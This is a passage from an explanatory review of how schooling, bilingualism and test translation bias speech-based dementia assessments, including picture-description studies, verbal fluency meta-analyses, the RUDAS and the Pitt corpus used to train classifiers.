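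The kitchen scene may also be a problem. *Cookie theft renewal*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, jokes about the picture's "1955-era vibe", and Lee, Choi and Sung (2024), in *Age-related changes in connected speech production*, cite criticism of its gender, racial and socioeconomic stereotypes. Viewers also have to infer some of its content. To say that the boy is stealing, they must assume that a jar in a high cupboard is off limits to children. A person who grew up without cookie jars or fitted kitchens might accurately say that a boy is getting food for his sister, and lose the point. Critics often raise this concern, but few studies have directly measured how much it lowers scores, and the evidence on schooling is much better.

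### A dog story told by 117 Brazilians

*Lower Education and Reading and Writing Habits Are Associated With Poorer Oral Discourse Production* (Malcorra, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) tested 117 healthy adults aged 51 to 82 in southern Brazil. They had between 0 and 20 years of schooling, with an average of 10, and most were blue-collar workers. All had passed the MMSE, with cutoffs adjusted for age and schooling, and none had problems in daily life that suggested dementia. The lowest MMSE score was 18, so the sample included some healthy people whom a fixed cutoff of 24 would have excluded.

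Participants looked at seven drawings and told the story "as if you were going to tell it to a friend". In the story, a boy takes a stray dog home, worries about his parents' reaction and hides the dog in a wardrobe. His mother finds it, asks him to explain and lets him keep it. The drawings stayed in view and there was no time limit.

The team computed 19 measures and grouped them into three scores. The macrostructure score combined the number of main points told, out of six, with the number of on-topic statements. The microstructure score combined 16 measures of whether statements were complete and how well they were connected. The third score was the rate of modalizations, which are comments on the story or on the speaker's own performance, such as "I don't know what this is". Participants also reported how often they read and wrote various kinds of text, averaging 12 on a scale from 0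 to 32.

Malcorra and colleagues then used hierarchical regression. This method predicts a score from a few traits, adds more traits in steps, and measures how much more of the variation in people's scores each step explains.

| Added at each step | Macrostructure | Microstructure | Modalizations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age and socioeconomic status | 6.8% | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| Education | 9.9% | 7.1% | 2.4% |
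| Reading and writing habits | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.8% |

Education made a statistically significant difference to macrostructure and microstructure, but not to modalizations. People with more frequent reading and writing habits made fewer comments about the task. Age made no significant difference to any of the three scores.

Ten percent of the variation can matter a good deal at a cutoff. The results imply that a healthy person with 4 years of schooling would score about 0.7 standard deviations lower on macrostructure than one of the same age and socioeconomic status with 15 years. If scores follow a bell curve, a cutoff that wrongly flagged 7% of healthy people with 15 years of schooling would wrongly flag about 24% of those with 4.

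The results for reading and writing are harder to interpret. These habits added nothing to the model once education was included. But people with more schooling usually read more, and because education entered the model first, its estimated effect includes any effect the two share. Reading habits may therefore still be related to how well people tell a story.

The scores also partly measure how much people said. The macrostructure score included the raw number of on-topic statements rather than their share of all statements. The microstructure score added a raw count of connected statements, about 10 on average, to 15 proportions that all averaged less than 1. The paper doesn't mention putting these on a common scale first. Without that step, the count would have dominated the score, and a short, error-free story would have scored low.

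### Norms from Hong Kong and Italy

Kong and colleagues' norms come from 149 healthy Cantonese speakers in Hong Kong. They described a colour photograph of a flood rescue, a line drawing of a cat rescue and two picture stories, and explained how to make an egg and ham sandwich. The team divided each age group into people with more and less schooling, and placed those aged 60 and over in the more-schooled group if they had at least seven years.

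In that age group, people with less schooling used an average of 89 words to describe the cat rescue and mentioned 22.5 information units. People with more schooling used 142 words and mentioned 28.6 units. The shorter descriptions contained less information in total but more per word. They also had a higher type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words (0.59 against 0.51). This ratio falls as a description gets longer, because speakers start to reuse words, so the higher figure doesn't mean that people with less schooling had larger vocabularies.

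Across all ages, people with more schooling used a greater number of different words in all five tasks. In four of the five, they also spoke faster, mentioned more information units and conveyed the main ideas better. In all five tasks, education did not significantly affect average utterance length, the balance of nouns and verbs, or how often people repeated or corrected themselves.

The exception was the flood photograph, where the two groups conveyed about the same amount of content. This is weak evidence that photographs are fairer than drawings. Both groups produced only about 10 information units for the photograph, against about 27 for the cat rescue, which left little room for a gap. The photograph also showed a different scene, and the two scorers agreed less on its information units than on those of the other tasks.

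*Standardization of the MultiLevel discourse Analysis (MLA)* (Marini, Petriglia and colleagues, 2026) provides norms from a much larger sample of 717 healthy Italian speakers aged 20 to 94. Each person described five pictures or picture stories, including the Cookie Theft. Among people of the same age, each extra year of schooling was associated with about 18 more words over the five descriptions (the average was 522) and 0.9 more words per minute. It was also associated with slightly fewer wrong words and grammatical errors, and with an increase of about half a percentage point in the share of complete sentences.

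The effect on local coherence was larger. Marini and colleagues counted an error when a word had no clear referent or when the speaker dropped a thought and never returned to it. Each year of schooling lowered the rate of such errors by 0.85 percentage points, while each year of age raised it by 0.28, so a year of schooling made about as much difference as three years of age. The rate also rose more steeply with age among people with less schooling, so the gap between them and people with more schooling was widest among the oldest, who are the most likely to take a dementia test.

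Education made no significant difference to cohesion errors, such as a linking word that fails to connect two statements, or to global coherence errors, which include off-topic, repeated and empty statements. In a model that assumed a steady decline with age, education seemed to slightly improve informativeness, the share of words that are both correct and relevant. That effect vanished when the team used a model in which decline could speed up in old age.

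The Italian result for global coherence seems to contradict the Brazilian one, in which people with more schooling stayed on topic better. The results probably differ because Malcorra and colleagues counted on-topic statements in the Brazilian study, while Marini and colleagues calculated the percentage of off-topic statements in the Italian one. People with more schooling say more, so they make more on-topic statements even if the same percentage of their statements is off topic. A measure can therefore appear to depend on education when it is a count but not when it is a percentage.

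All the Italian volunteers had to pass the MoCA as well as separate naming and comprehension tests. That may have excluded some healthy people with little schooling, in which case the real gaps are wider.

### Which differences look like dementia

Low schooling can cause a false positive when it shifts a measure in the same direction as dementia does, and a missed case when it shifts the measure the other way.

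| Measure | With less schooling | With dementia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information units and main ideas | Fewer | Fewer |
| Speaking speed | Slower | Slower |
| Unclear references and dropped thoughts | More | More |
| Wrong but related words | More | More |
| Complete sentences | Fewer | Often little change at first |
| Total number of words | Fewer | Varies between studies |
| Comments on the task | More among people who seldom read or write | Studies disagree |
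| Share of off-topic, repeated or empty statements | No clear change | Higher |
| Repetitions and self-corrections | No clear change | Often more |
| Information per word | Higher in some tasks | Lower |
| Type-token ratio | Higher in some tasks | Lower |

Malcorra and colleagues took their task and measures from an earlier study of people with Alzheimer's disease. In that study, the patients differed from healthy people mainly in how many main points they told, in global coherence and in ellipsis (leaving out words that the listener can supply). A low count of main points could therefore come from Alzheimer's disease or from leaving school at ten. Unclear references are at least as worrying. They are a typical sign of Alzheimer's disease in this task, but in the Italian data, healthy people with little schooling made more errors in the category that includes them.

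Information per word is likely to skew results in the opposite direction. If a patient with little schooling gives a short, dense description, a classifier that relies on this measure may label the patient healthy. Such a classifier could raise few false alarms in this group but miss people who are ill.

The share of off-topic and empty statements looks like the most promising measure. Malcorra and colleagues write that many studies have found that Alzheimer's disease affects global coherence more than any other aspect of speech, and in Italy global coherence didn't depend clearly on schooling. But the Italian finding comes from a single set of norms, and trained raters scored the speech by hand, so an automatic version might not give the same result.

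People with little schooling tend to give brief descriptions with a lot of information per word, while people with dementia tend to give emptier ones. A classifier that combines several measures could in principle tell the two patterns apart, but it would need training recordings from healthy people with little schooling. None of these three studies tested patients alongside its healthy volunteers, so they can't show how well this would work.

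### Why schooling might change a description

One explanation is that people have to learn to read line drawings. *Formal Schooling Influences Two- but Not Three-Dimensional Naming Skills* (Reis, Petersson and colleagues, 2001) compared people who had never learned to read with people who could. The illiterate participants named solid objects as well as the literate ones did, but they named pictures of common objects less accurately and more slowly. They evidently knew the words, so the difficulty must have been in getting from the picture to the word.

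Other naming studies had similar results but can't isolate the cause. In the Brazilian study *Knowledge of semantic categories in normal aged*, illiterate participants named only 60% of the pictures correctly, but they were older than the other groups. *Illiteracy and dementia* describes a comparison of 100 illiterate people with 100 professionals, in which the illiterate group produced wrong words when naming drawings. Those two groups must have differed in many ways besides literacy.

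The same problem has arisen in research on brain damage, where critics of one well-known project argued that its findings about illiterate patients reflected their difficulty with drawings rather than their injuries. *Literacy as a determining factor for brain organization* replies that the project had compared these patients with healthy illiterate people, which should remove the effect of schooling. This comparison is also the right safeguard for dementia research, but few studies recruit the healthy, unschooled volunteers it requires.

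Unfamiliar drawings can't be the whole explanation. In Hong Kong, education had its clearest effect on information units in the sandwich task, in which people describe a familiar procedure rather than work out a scene. People aged 60 and over with less schooling gave 11.3 units and those with more gave 17.8, a wider gap than for the cat rescue. The examiners did use pictures to prompt this task, but it's unlikely that people left out steps because they couldn't recognise a drawing of something as familiar as an egg.

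A second explanation fits this result better. Describing a picture to someone who is also looking at it is odd, because in ordinary conversation people don't need to say what their listener can already see, or explain to an adult how to make a sandwich. Schools train children to do this by having them give full answers to questions when the teacher already knows the answer. A person without that training might reasonably point and say "this one's taking that".

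Malcorra and colleagues cite a study that fits this account. In it, older people with less education used more pointing words, such as "this" and "here", while those with more education used more words that linked their statements. A listener who can see the picture will understand "this one", but a classifier that has only the transcript may treat it as an unclear reference.

To guard against this, Marini and colleagues turned the screen away from the examiner, told participants that the examiner didn't know which picture would appear, and asked them to avoid words like "here" and "this". People with less schooling still made more local coherence errors, so a shared view of the picture can't explain the whole gap. The precautions may have reduced the gap, but nobody tested the same people with a picture the examiner could also see.

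Vocabulary probably plays some part. In Hong Kong, people with more schooling used more different words in every task, though they also talked for longer in most of them. The Italian results are stronger evidence because they are percentages, which don't rise simply because someone talks for longer. They show that people with less schooling more often chose a wrong but related word, such as "tree" for "flower". Among the Brazilian participants, however, reading habits explained nothing beyond education about how much of the story they told, which suggests that vocabulary does not matter mainly because of current reading.

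Schooling also teaches people the grammar of written language, in which sentences are complete and each noun and verb has its standard ending. This could explain why Italians with more schooling produced more complete sentences. One of Malcorra and colleagues' measures counts "os menino" (literally "the boy" with a plural "the") as an error because standard Portuguese requires "os meninos". Brazilians often drop that ending in everyday speech, especially if they have had little schooling. A score that penalises this measures how close a person's speech is to written Portuguese, which has nothing to do with dementia.

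Cognitive reserve could also contribute, since Marini and colleagues found that coherence declined more slowly with age among people with more schooling. But they tested each person only once, and the oldest Italians grew up in different times and had much less schooling on average. The study therefore can't separate slower decline from differences present since youth.

### New pictures for old

Researchers have tried to improve the task by changing the picture. Language Log describes an updated Cookie Theft picture that Shauna Berube and colleagues presented in 2018, with a modified background and characters and more objects and actions. The team collected reference scores from healthy speakers (50, according to Marini and colleagues) and compared them with the scores of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Kong and colleagues note that the reference scores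 aren't divided by education. The new picture may well be less dated, but these scores can't show whether it is fairer to people with little schooling.

Lee and colleagues tested a picture designed for Korea. The standard Korean test uses a beach scene adapted from the Western Aphasia Battery, an English-language test. The new picture shows people picnicking, cycling and playing beside the Han River in Seoul. It contains more people and animals doing things, partly because verbs are especially important in Korean. The team asked 24 younger and 22 older adults to describe both pictures, and both age groups produced more informative words per minute for the river scene.

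The gap between the two age groups in informative words per minute was about the same for both pictures, and the gap in nouns and verbs per utterance was wider for the river picture. A richer scene gives fluent speakers more to talk about, so it can increase a difference between groups even as it helps everyone.

The experiment also doesn't show that cultural familiarity produced the extra words. The river scene had nine people or animals in action and the beach scene six, which could account for the difference by itself. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need people from another country to describe both pictures as well. Lee and colleagues didn't compare levels of education either, and both of their age groups averaged about 14 years of schooling. They also mention a Turkish study in which a locally adapted picture drew out more of the grammatical features distinctive of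 Turkish than the Cookie Theft did. The adapted picture therefore gives a better sample of the language, but this result isn't evidence of a smaller gap between groups.

Education affected how much content people conveyed even when they told a story from a series of pictures, as in the Brazilian dog story and both of the Hong Kong picture stories. A series might still help people who struggle to organise a description of a single scene.

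Shafiyan and colleagues asked whether the original picture has become outdated. They compared descriptions by 36 healthy people and 17 with MCI, recorded in the United States in the 1980s, with descriptions by 15 healthy people and 11 with MCI from the 2020s. The healthy people of the 2020s mentioned more of the 22 information units than those of the 1980s, the opposite of what would be expected if the old-fashioned kitchen confused modern viewers. Among people with MCI, the 2020s group used more words but mentioned fewer different units per word.

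The team suggests that the healthy speakers of the 2020s did better because they had more education, and that the later MCI group may have been more severely impaired, but it tested neither explanation. The groups were small, and the team compared several measures in each, so one or two differences could have arisen by chance. Still, the results give no sign that the picture has become harder for healthy people to describe. They also suggest a problem for classifiers trained on the 1980s recordings, because the amount of detail that was normal for a healthy speaker then may be low for one today.

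## Verbal fluency and naming in a second language

Even well-educated, healthy people can score poorly on a speech test if they take it in a language they learned later. The disadvantage is largest in picture naming, smaller in category fluency and smallest in letter fluency. This pattern complicates diagnosis because category fluency also tends to decline before letter fluency in early Alzheimer's disease.

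### How large the gap is

*Semantic and letter fluency in Spanish-English bilinguals* (Gollan, Montoya and Werner, 2002) compared bilinguals with English monolinguals on 12 categories, 10 letters and two kinds of proper name. The bilinguals produced fewer words on every kind of task, and the gap was larger and more consistent for categories. They made no more errors than the monolinguals.

*Does bilingualism come with linguistic costs?* (Bylund, Antfolk and colleagues, 2022) combined 478 comparisons between bilingual and monolingual adults from 130 studies. The table gives the average gaps in standard deviations. The last column corrects for publication bias, the tendency for small studies that find no gap to stay unpublished.

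| Comparison with monolinguals | Average gap | Corrected gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picture naming | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Category fluency | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Letter fluency | 0.15 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| All tasks, tested in the first language | 0.11 (not significant) | −0.05 (not significant) |
| All tasks, tested in a second language | 0.86 | 0.73 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a clinic that flags anyone more than 1.5 standard deviations below the monolingual average will wrongly flag about 7% of healthy monolinguals. It will wrongly flag about 12% of a healthy group whose average is 0.31 standard deviations lower, and about 26% if the gap is 0.86. The 26% figure probably overstates the problem for fluency tests, because nearly half of the comparisons involved picture naming. Among people tested in a second language, the gap was 0.98 for groups who had learned it before the age of ten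 and 1.34 for those who had learned it later.

A bilingual person's first language isn't always the stronger one, which may explain why earlier studies often found that bilinguals named fewer words even in their stronger language, despite the tiny gap in the first language. A child of Mexican immigrants to Texas may learn Spanish at home, go to school in English and end up with a much larger English vocabulary. *Modeling lexical abilities of heritage language and L2 speakers* describes this as the usual pattern for people who grow up with a minority language. Bylund and colleagues' method counts an English test of such a person as a second-language test. Some healthy people may therefore score below monolingual norms in their best language, and switching languages would lower their scores further.

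Bylund and colleagues also conclude that people who learn two languages from birth have no disadvantage. The evidence for this is weak, because only about 5% of the comparisons involved such people, and their results did not differ significantly from those of people who had learned one language after the other.

The largest single study contradicts the older view. Taler and Johns (2022), in *Using big data to understand bilingual performance in semantic fluency*, analysed a one-minute animal fluency task that 12,875 Canadians aged 45 to 85 had done in English. Bilinguals whose first language was English named the most animals, followed by monolinguals and then people who had learned English second. The order was the same at every level of age, education and income.

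This doesn't show that learning a second language improves fluency. English speakers who are good with words may be more likely to learn French, as Taler and Johns suggest. About 69% of the bilinguals with English as their first language were in the higher education group, compared with 42% of the monolinguals, and dividing people into two levels of education can't fully remove that difference. The survey also didn't measure how well anyone spoke English.

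Other results are also mixed. *Executive Processes Underpin the Bilingual Advantage on Phonemic Fluency* reports that bilinguals did better than monolinguals on letter fluency. *Bilingual disadvantages are systematically compensated by bilingual advantages across tasks and populations* describes two studies in which bilinguals did better on letter fluency but worse on category fluency, which makes their profile look even more like early Alzheimer's disease. *A cross-sectional and longitudinal study on the protective effect of bilingualism* found almost identical category fluency in 60 monolingual and 39 bilingual patients with MCI (10.6 and 10.7 words), but with so few patients, it could have missed a difference of half a word.

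The disadvantage in a second language is well established. It is doubtful that bilinguals have any disadvantage in a first language they still use every day.

### Competition, practice and vocabulary

One explanation for bilinguals' lower verbal fluency scores is that their two languages compete. Both stay active to some degree, so a Spanish speaker listing vegetables in English may think of "zanahoria" and have to suppress it before saying "carrot". Sandoval, Gollan and colleagues (2010), in *What causes the bilingual disadvantage in verbal fluency?*, found that bilinguals took longer to produce their first word and that their later words were also delayed. A small vocabulary alone can't easily explain this, because someone who knows few words but retrieves them at normal speed should say most of them early and then run out. The bilinguals also accidentally used words from their stronger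 language when speaking their weaker one, but almost never the reverse.

Another explanation is lack of practice. Bilinguals divide their speaking time between two languages, so they use each word less often, and the link between its meaning and its sound stays weaker. Santiago‐Mejias, Hromas and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing language challenges in bilingual neuropsychological assessments*, note that this should affect rare words most, especially in picture naming. Evidence from fluency tests is mixed. In Taler and Johns's data, second-language speakers named animals that were more common than those monolinguals named, but Sandoval and colleagues' bilinguals produced rarer words.

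Competition between languages is hard to separate from lack of practice. *Other Language Proficiency Predicts Unique Variance in Verbal Fluency* reports that people who knew their other language better produced fewer words in the test language, even when statistical models held their knowledge of the test language equal. This suggests competition, but someone with excellent Spanish has probably also spent less time speaking English, and the paper acknowledges that its models can't rule out this explanation.

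A smaller vocabulary in each language probably also contributes, and it helps explain why category fluency is harder than letter fluency. Blumenfeld, Bobb and Marian (2016) point out that category fluency depends on knowing specific words within a small area of meaning, while letter fluency can draw on the whole vocabulary. A person who doesn't know the English words "otter" and "heron" can name two fewer animals, but can easily find other words that begin with O and H. Taler and Johns describe an earlier study in which bilinguals with large vocabularies did as well as monolinguals on category fluency.

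If divided exposure were the main cause, people who used the test language more should have had smaller gaps. Bylund and colleagues found no clear relationship of this kind, but they only had each group's average exposure, which could easily hide one.

### The Cookie Theft picture in two languages

Comparisons between bilinguals and monolinguals always involve different people, who may differ in schooling, income or health. Botezatu, Weissheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Graph structure analysis of speech production among second language learners*, avoided this problem by testing the same people in two languages. The participants were 79 healthy university students who spoke English as their first language, 54 of them learning Spanish and 25 learning Chinese. Each student described the Cookie Theft picture for five minutes in each language, English first. The students also did category and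 letter fluency tasks in both languages.

| Average result | Spanish learners, in English | Spanish learners, in Spanish | Chinese learners, in English | Chinese learners, in Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words per minute describing the picture | 157 | 57 | 121 | 77 |
| Words per category in one minute | 19.0 | 6.2 | 18.5 | 7.4 |
| Words per letter in one minute | 15.8 | 7.9 | 17.0 | 8.6 (estimated) |

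The participants produced only six words per category, though they were healthy, about 20 years old, and had produced three times as many a little earlier. A clinician would have good reason to suspect impairment in a native speaker with the same score.

The team also measured how connected each description was. Their software turned the transcript into a graph, with a point for each different word and an arrow from each word to the next, and counted the points in the largest connected part. For example, a stretch of 20 different words scores 20 if the speaker doesn't break off, but 10 if the speaker breaks off halfway and starts again with entirely new words, because the graph then splits into two pieces. Repeating words also lowers the score, because a repeated word adds no new point. The software repeated this count along the whole transcript, moving forward two words at a time, and averaged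 the results so that talkative students had no advantage.

In English, the students' fluency scores had no significant relationship with how connected their descriptions were. In the new language, the two fluency scores together explained 22% of the variation in connectedness among the Spanish learners and 29% among the Chinese learners. Students who could find few words tended to give more broken or repetitive descriptions. Earlier research had linked low connectedness to dementia, but in these healthy students it was associated with a small vocabulary.

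The experiment tested how connectedness relates to fluency, not whether average connectedness fell when students changed languages. The Chinese result is also weaker than it looks. Chinese has no agreed version of the letter task, so the team estimated those scores statistically from the other data, and the estimates were the main predictor of connectedness. Every student also described the picture in English first, so practice may have improved the second description.

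These students were beginners, who rated their ability in the new language at just under 4 out of 10. An immigrant who has worked in English for 40 years would show a much smaller effect. The experiment is good evidence that language alone can produce very low scores, but a clinic can't use it to decide how many points to allow for a typical older bilingual.

### Second language or dementia

Taler and Johns compared the kinds of animals people named as well as the number. They used a language model to measure how similar in meaning each animal was to the one before; "dog, cat" counts as closer than "dog, squid". Second-language speakers named animals that were more common and closer together in meaning. The researchers had earlier found a similar pattern in people who went on to develop MCI. People seem to fall back on familiar words that are close in meaning when searching memory becomes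 harder, whether because of disease or an unfamiliar language.

| Feature | Healthy person in a second language | Person with Alzheimer's disease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Slower | Slower |
| Pauses | More, to find words and build sentences | More, mainly to find words |
| Sentences | Shorter and simpler, with grammatical errors | Often grammatical at first, shorter later |
| Choice of words | Common words | Common words, often vague ones |
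| Animal fluency | Fewer animals, closer in meaning | Fewer animals, closer in meaning |
| Repetition | Repeats words for lack of alternatives | Also repeats ideas after forgetting them |
| The person's other language | Usually much better | Usually affected too |
| Change over several years | Little, if use stays the same | Decline |

The last two features separate the groups best, but neither can be obtained from a single recording in one language, which is the usual input to a classifier. Researchers in Sheffield and Bradford have examined the errors that classifiers make on multilingual speakers.

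Testing people in both their languages can still give misleading results. Some emigrants gradually lose words in a first language they no longer use, so they may do badly in both languages without being ill. Crane and colleagues describe research in which some bilingual patients with Alzheimer's disease declined equally in both languages, while others lost more of the weaker one. A doctor might dismiss the greater loss in the weaker language as lack of practice.

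*Redefining the norms* (Hausmann, García and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of mistake is common. When a multilingual patient produces few words on a fluency test, clinicians often attribute this to limited knowledge of the language and leave the diagnosis open. The patient may then wait longer for a brain scan, speech therapy or medication. Allowing for language therefore involves the same tradeoff as allowing for schooling.

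### Why a translated test is a different test

Testing people in their own language can reduce language bias, but translation can change how hard a test is. For letter fluency, Botezatu and colleagues used F, A and S in English but P, M and R in Spanish, because the number of familiar words beginning with a given letter varies between languages.

Every language has words for animals, which makes category fluency seem easier to translate, but those words differ in length. In 1998, Daniel Kempler and colleagues compared healthy older people from several ethnic groups in the United States, each tested in their own language. Vietnamese speakers named the most animals and Spanish speakers the fewest. Word length may account for part of the gap, since Vietnamese animal names are mostly one syllable long and Spanish ones tend to be longer.

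Picture naming has a similar problem. Hausmann and colleagues point out that even closely related languages don't match word for word, so the translated name of a picture may be rarer or less familiar than the original. Test designers often check a translation by having a second person translate it back into the original language. The team considers this inadequate, because a word can translate back correctly and still be far less familiar to the people taking the test. The team recommends trying out the translated items on speakers of the language and checking statistically that the items work in the same way.

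Interpreters can introduce other errors. According to Hausmann and colleagues, 90% of clinicians in Europe still rely on family members to interpret. A daughter interpreting for her father may unintentionally give him hints or correct his answers. If he says "the thing for serving soup" and she translates it as "ladle", the examiner will record a correct answer and miss the problem the test is meant to find. Trained interpreters are less likely to help the patient, but they may also correct odd grammar or a wrong word unless they know that such errors matter for the diagnosis.

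Even a perfectly translated test needs norms from people with a similar background to the person tested. Suppose a London clinic gives a Spanish test to a woman who left a village in Ecuador at 20 and has spoken mostly English for 50 years. Norms from Madrid would compare her with city dwellers who probably had more schooling and who speak Spanish all day. Norms from Ecuador would fit her childhood better, but not her 50 years of speaking mostly English.

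### Tests built for mixed populations

Some tests avoid part of the problem by relying less on language. The best known is the Rowland Universal Dementia Assessment Scale (RUDAS), which Joella Storey, Jeffrey Rowland and colleagues published in Sydney in 2004. They took advice from people of many cultural backgrounds and designed the test to be given through an interpreter.

The RUDAS has 30 points. The person remembers a four-item shopping list (8 points), points to parts of the body on request (5), copies an alternating hand movement (2), draws a cube (3), explains how to cross a busy road safely (4) and names animals for up to a minute (8). The test requires no reading, writing or arithmetic. The animal task gives one point per animal, up to eight, so a healthy bilingual who names 12 animals gets the same score as a monolingual who names 20. The cap removes most of the bilingual disadvantage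 but also makes the task less sensitive to mild decline. The cube remains a weakness, since White and colleagues found that copying one depends on schooling.

In the original RUDAS study of 90 older people, scores of 22 or below identified 89% of those with dementia and wrongly flagged 2% of the others. Neither preferred language nor years of education affected the results. Later studies found lower accuracy, and a 2015 meta-analysis by Raza Naqvi and colleagues estimated that the test identifies 77% of people with dementia and wrongly flags 14% of those without it. Among 1,000 older people, 50 of them with dementia, the test would find about 39 cases and raise about 134 false alarms at those rates, compared with about 45 and 19 at the original rates. The RUDAS isn't highly accurate, but it still seems to depend less on language and schooling than the MMSE does.

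Researchers have also developed naming tests for use across languages, including the Naming Assessment in Multicultural Europe and the Multilingual Naming Test. Hausmann and colleagues suggest using colour pictures or real objects instead of line drawings where suitable norms exist. This fits the finding that people who never learned to read named real objects as well as readers did, but named drawings less well.

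### Proposals for testing multilingual people

Hausmann and colleagues recommend that clinicians first record which languages a person speaks, when and where they learned each one, how often they use it and which language they went to school in. Clinicians should then use norms from multilingual people where possible, and report fluency and naming scores both with and without words from the other language. A patient who says "perro" for a picture of a dog has recognised it and found a word for it, but would score zero on that item if only words in the test language counted. Comparing the two scores also shows whether the patient is switching languages to cover up a difficulty. For AI tools, the team recommends publishing sensitivity and false alarm rates separately for each language group.

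An Alzheimer's research centre in South Texas has tried to make the choice of test language more objective. Santiago‐Mejias and colleagues explain that people may overstate their English because it carries higher social status. Bilingual participants therefore do a letter fluency task in both languages, with F and L in English and P and M in Spanish. The centre then calculates an index, in effect the English share of all the words produced. It tests people in English if the index is 0.51 or more and in Spanish if it is 0.49 or less. People at 0.5 choose for themselves.

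This rule is too sharp for such a rough measure. Someone who produces 20 English words and 19 Spanish ones has an index of 0.513, so a difference of one word decides the language of the whole examination. The rule also assumes that the English and Spanish letters are equally easy. The index's designers counted everyone between 0.34 and 0.66 as bilingual, but the Texas team rejected those limits because they would have classified 95% of its participants as bilingual. The team plans to develop better thresholds.

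The main practical objection to multilingual norms is the number of people they would require. Twenty languages make 190 pairs, or 380 if the norms distinguish which language came first. With three age bands and three levels of schooling, that becomes 3,420 groups. At 50 healthy volunteers per group, the norms would need 171,000 people, without accounting for third languages or the age at which people learned the second. Some of the groups would contain hardly anyone. Existing data offer little help because, according to Crane and colleagues, the American network of Alzheimer's research centres collected most of its data in English until recently.

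Hausmann and colleagues acknowledge that time, money and a shortage of suitable materials will limit what clinics can do. They call for norms in minority languages that many people in a country speak, and for shared data such as an existing set of pictures with naming norms in 32 languages. A statistical model could also estimate the expected score from a person's age, schooling and proficiency, without a separate reference group for every combination. But the model would need a measure of proficiency that dementia doesn't lower, and dementia lowers scores on most tests of speaking ability.

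Repeated testing requires fewer assumptions. If a woman names 14 animals in English one year and 9 two years later, the drop is a warning sign whatever the norm for her languages, provided she still uses English as much as before. Someone who first comes to a clinic when already forgetful has no earlier score, so the clinician has to rely more on the family's account of how the person used to speak and manage daily life.

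## The Pitt corpus and what classifiers learn from it

Many classifiers that detect dementia from English speech were trained on the Pitt corpus, a set of University of Pittsburgh recordings in which a few hundred patients and healthy volunteers describe the Cookie Theft picture. The patients had on average about two years less schooling than the volunteers, so a classifier trained on these recordings could learn to recognise signs of schooling as well as signs of disease.

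### The people in the recordings

Becker, Boller and colleagues (1994), in *The Natural History of Alzheimer's Disease*, describe 319 people who joined the university's Alzheimer Research Program between March 1983 and March 1988. The team recruited them from the university's geriatric clinic and through local doctors, support groups, and radio and television announcements. Everyone had to be over 44, have schooling beyond seventh grade and score above 10 on the MMSE. Patients also had to have been able to read and write English fluently before they became ill.

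The team followed the patients for years and removed those who turned out to have something other than Alzheimer's disease. This left 181 patients and 101 controls.

| | Controls | Patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average age | 63.8 | 71.4 |
| Average years of schooling | 14.3 | 12.1 |
| Women | 56% | 67% |
| Average MMSE score | 29.1 | 18.4 |
| Range of MMSE scores | 26–30 | 8–30 |

Everyone in both groups had at least eight years of schooling, so the corpus contains none of the people whom the MMSE misjudges most often. The paper's participant table lists handedness but not race, ethnicity or first language. Researchers have nevertheless trained classifiers on these recordings and tested them on speakers in Britain and Chile.

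TalkBank, a data-sharing project, hosts the corpus in its DementiaBank collection and now lists 104 controls, 208 people with dementia and 85 with an unknown diagnosis. Participants returned yearly, so many recorded more than one picture description. *Beyond Individual Features* counts 552 transcripts from 292 people. Only the patients' recordings include fluency, story recall and sentence-making tasks, so any comparison of the two groups has to use picture description, in which healthy people with less schooling tend to say less.

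### How far schooling alone separates the groups

Imagine a program that knows only how long people went to school and guesses that the less educated of any two people is the patient. Its AUC is the chance that a random control has more schooling than a random patient. Suppose schooling follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation, σ, in both groups, and the group averages differ by Δ years. The difference between a random control and a random patient then averages Δ and has a standard deviation of σ√2. The chance that it is above zero is

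AUC = Φ(*d*/√2), with *d* = Δ/σ,

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

In the Pitt corpus, Δ is 2.2 years and σ is 2.9, so *d* is 0.76 and the AUC is about 0.70. With equal numbers of patients and controls, a cutoff of 13.2 years of schooling would classify 65% of people correctly without using their speech. These figures are approximate because schooling clusters at 12 and 16 years. Age separates the groups slightly better, with an AUC of 0.74. If age and schooling were unrelated within each group, a program that used both would reach an AUC of about 0.80.

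*A 60-second interpretable voice model for early dementia screening* (Mekulu, Aqlan and Yang, 2026) used transcripts from 98 controls, who averaged 14.0 years of schooling, and 168 patients, who averaged 12.2. Schooling alone would again give an AUC of about 0.70. The classifier, which works from transcripts and does not adjust for age or education, reached 0.858. At a threshold chosen to catch 90% of patients, it also wrongly flagged 35% of healthy speakers. Two of its eight features are the total numbers of nouns and adverbs, which depend on how long a person talks.

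Most of the 0.858 can't be attributed to schooling, because a speech classifier can detect schooling only through its traces in speech, which are fairly faint. If a speech score has a correlation of *R* with schooling, a schooling gap of *d* shifts the score by only *R* × *d*. In Malcorra and colleagues' Brazilian data, education accounted for 9.9% of the variation in how much of the story people told, a correlation of about 0.31. The Pitt schooling gap would then shift that score by 0.24 standard deviations and give an AUC of 0.57. Even a program that recovered half the variation in schooling from speech would reach only 0.65 from the schooling gap alone.

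The effect on individuals is more worrying. Based on the published Pitt averages, the odds of being a patient rise by a factor of about 1.3 for each year less of schooling, so a person with 8 years has around eight times the odds of a person with 16. Low education seems to be a risk factor for dementia, but this ratio also reflects who volunteered in Pittsburgh and that the controls were born later, when people generally stayed at school longer. A classifier that learns even part of this pattern will count speech typical of less educated people as evidence of dementia, even in places where the ratio is quite different.

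### Matching for age and sex

Researchers usually compare their classifiers on smaller, more carefully chosen subsets of the corpus. The best known comes from the 2020 ADReSS competition, which Luz, Haider and colleagues (2020) describe in *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech*. The organisers chose 78 patients and 78 controls so that both groups had the same number of men and the same number of women in every five-year age band. They used one recording per person, because a classifier trained on someone's first visit and tested on their second may simply recognise the speaker. They kept 48 people for testing. Their own simple classifiers classified 75% of these people correctly using transcripts and 62.5% using sound alone, where guessing would get 50%.

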